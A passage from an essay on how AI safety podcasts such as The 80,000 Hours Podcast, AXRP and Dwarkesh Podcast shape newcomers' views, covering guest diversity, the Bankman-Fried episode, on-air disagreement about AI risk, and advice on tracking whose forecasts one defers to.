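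FAR AI's interviews allow a rough comparison, because the interviewer picked people partly for their diversity of opinion and background. Eight of the 17 have been guests on AXRP, but only four have been on The 80,000 Hours Podcast. Four of the people who have been on neither show held views that listeners might otherwise miss:

- Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She was more worried that AI would lock in extreme inequality, and supported open-source models as a remedy.
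- Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to learn society's unwritten rules would destroy the trust that banks and courts depend on.
- Holly Elmore wanted campaigners to win over the public instead of seeking influence inside AI companies.
- David Krueger thought people were too scared of sensational language such as "AI might take over", which he considered useful for getting attention.

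The comparison is loose because the interviewer also favoured people who were easy to find. Eight of the 17 thought AI safety was too insular, but they mostly meant its distance from universities, the social sciences and AI ethics researchers, rather than where its members lived.

There is fairly good evidence that these podcasts draw on a narrow group of guests, but how this affects people entering the field is conjecture. A student in Nairobi might conclude from the shows that safety researchers have to live in California. The same student can also listen for free while a Berkeley researcher explains a project for two hours, which would have been hard to do before podcasts.

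### Role models who fail

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away most of his fortune. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury in New York convicted him of fraud. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a positive example of one of its highly rated career paths, earning money to donate it. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours said it regretted this decision and felt humbled by it.

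The 80,000 Hours podcast contributed to Sam Bankman-Fried's reputation. It released a long interview with him in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. Wiblin released an episode with his thoughts on the bankruptcy that November. 80,000 Hours still had Bankman-Fried on its public list of guests in July 2026, which seems right, since removing him would hide the mistake. MacAskill's interview in April 2026 included eight minutes on whether effective altruism was recovering from the affair, according to 80,000 Hours.

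Of the four harms, this one has the clearest evidence that something went wrong. The collapse of FTX significantly disrupted 80,000 Hours. Its chief executive went on leave to run its parent charity, and the organisation began to revise parts of its advice. But nobody has counted the listeners who followed Bankman-Fried's career path, which had nothing to do with technical AI safety.

A bad role model might be harder to recognise in AI safety. Amodei was advising listeners on how to get into the field years before he ran Anthropic. Five of the people in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing, even though all three were founded partly out of concern about safety. Whether Amodei is a good role model depends on whether people should work for AI companies, which is still disputed.

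### Disagreement on air

Hosts could reduce most of these risks by inviting some of the many people who disagree. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked people to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others, and concluded that the field was more divided than an outsider might guess.

| Question | Some people said | Others said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What will the first human-level AI be like? | A language model with improvements (7) | Something quite different (4) |
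| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a convincing story? | Yes, to some degree (7) | No (2) |
| Should governments regulate AI development? | Yes (7) | Not enthusiastic (2) |
| Is it good to campaign for a pause? | Yes (1) | No (3) |

The numbers don't add up to 17 because not every topic came up in every interview. The real range was probably wider still, because nobody from MIRI, where researchers tend to be among the most pessimistic, was available for an interview.

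The 80,000 Hours Podcast has covered part of that missing range. In February 2026, Harms argued that an AI vastly smarter than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would probably cause human extinction, and that training will produce such goals by default. Wiblin spent about eight minutes asking him why few AI researchers agree. Fourteen weeks later, the show released an interview with Shah, titled as an explanation of where he disagrees with "doomers". 80,000 Hours begins its description of the episode by saying that most people working on AI safety think AI systems will probably end up with catastrophic goals unless people make a massive effort to prevent it.

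Someone who heard both episodes would have a fair idea of the disagreement. But together they last nearly five and a half hours, more than the average subscriber heard in all of 2024, and many people will have heard only one or neither. Shah and Harms also recorded their interviews separately, so neither could answer the other.

In September 2026, Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast released a debate about AI improving itself, which spent almost 19 minutes on the strongest case against it. But all three guests were researchers at AI companies, so the debate represented only a fairly small part of the field. In the 2023 Christiano interview, Patel asked about Christiano's disagreements with another researcher, Carl Shulman, but this came almost three hours in and lasted less than seven minutes. Hosts could raise such disagreements much earlier, while most of the audience is still listening.

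An interviewer can also challenge a guest's reasoning when nobody from the other side is present. Greenblatt had to answer Patel's objections, including his suspicion that AI progress depends on data from human experts and that this data will remain scarce, whereas the author of an article chooses which objections to answer. Listeners can then decide which step of the argument is weakest, which is harder when they hear only a forecast from a friend.

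A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* argued that people often think they are updating on somebody's technical reasons when they are using those reasons as an excuse to defer. Clarke replied that he had done this "loads" himself. Podcast listeners could test themselves by asking whether the same argument would have persuaded them if a stranger had made it.

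### Everyone starts by trusting someone

Influence is also concentrated among a few writers. Nine people in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, chiefly from Yudkowsky's essays and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Both were influential before any of the three podcasts existed. Without the podcasts, newcomers would probably still rely on a few authors. Filan's 56 guests may have made the field's influences more varied, at least for the few thousand people who listen to AXRP. A single general show can instead concentrate influence, as Sam Harris's did when it accounted for more than half of podcast introductions to effective altruism.

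Beginners also have to defer to somebody. A student choosing her first project can't evaluate every argument about AI risk, and she would be foolish to ignore people who have worked on it for ten years. She can still look for evidence that a person deserves her trust on a particular question. For example, Cotra came third out of 413 people in a contest to forecast AI developments, according to 80,000 Hours. That is a good reason to take her timelines seriously, but a weaker reason to copy her choice of research. Nanda keeps his own timelines private, so his admirers can't adopt them.

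Clarke's advice takes very little effort to follow. If the student's plan assumes advanced AI by 2040 because Cotra thought so in 2022, she can write "Cotra, 2022" beside that date. She will then know whose more recent interviews to look for before committing to a five-year doctorate.
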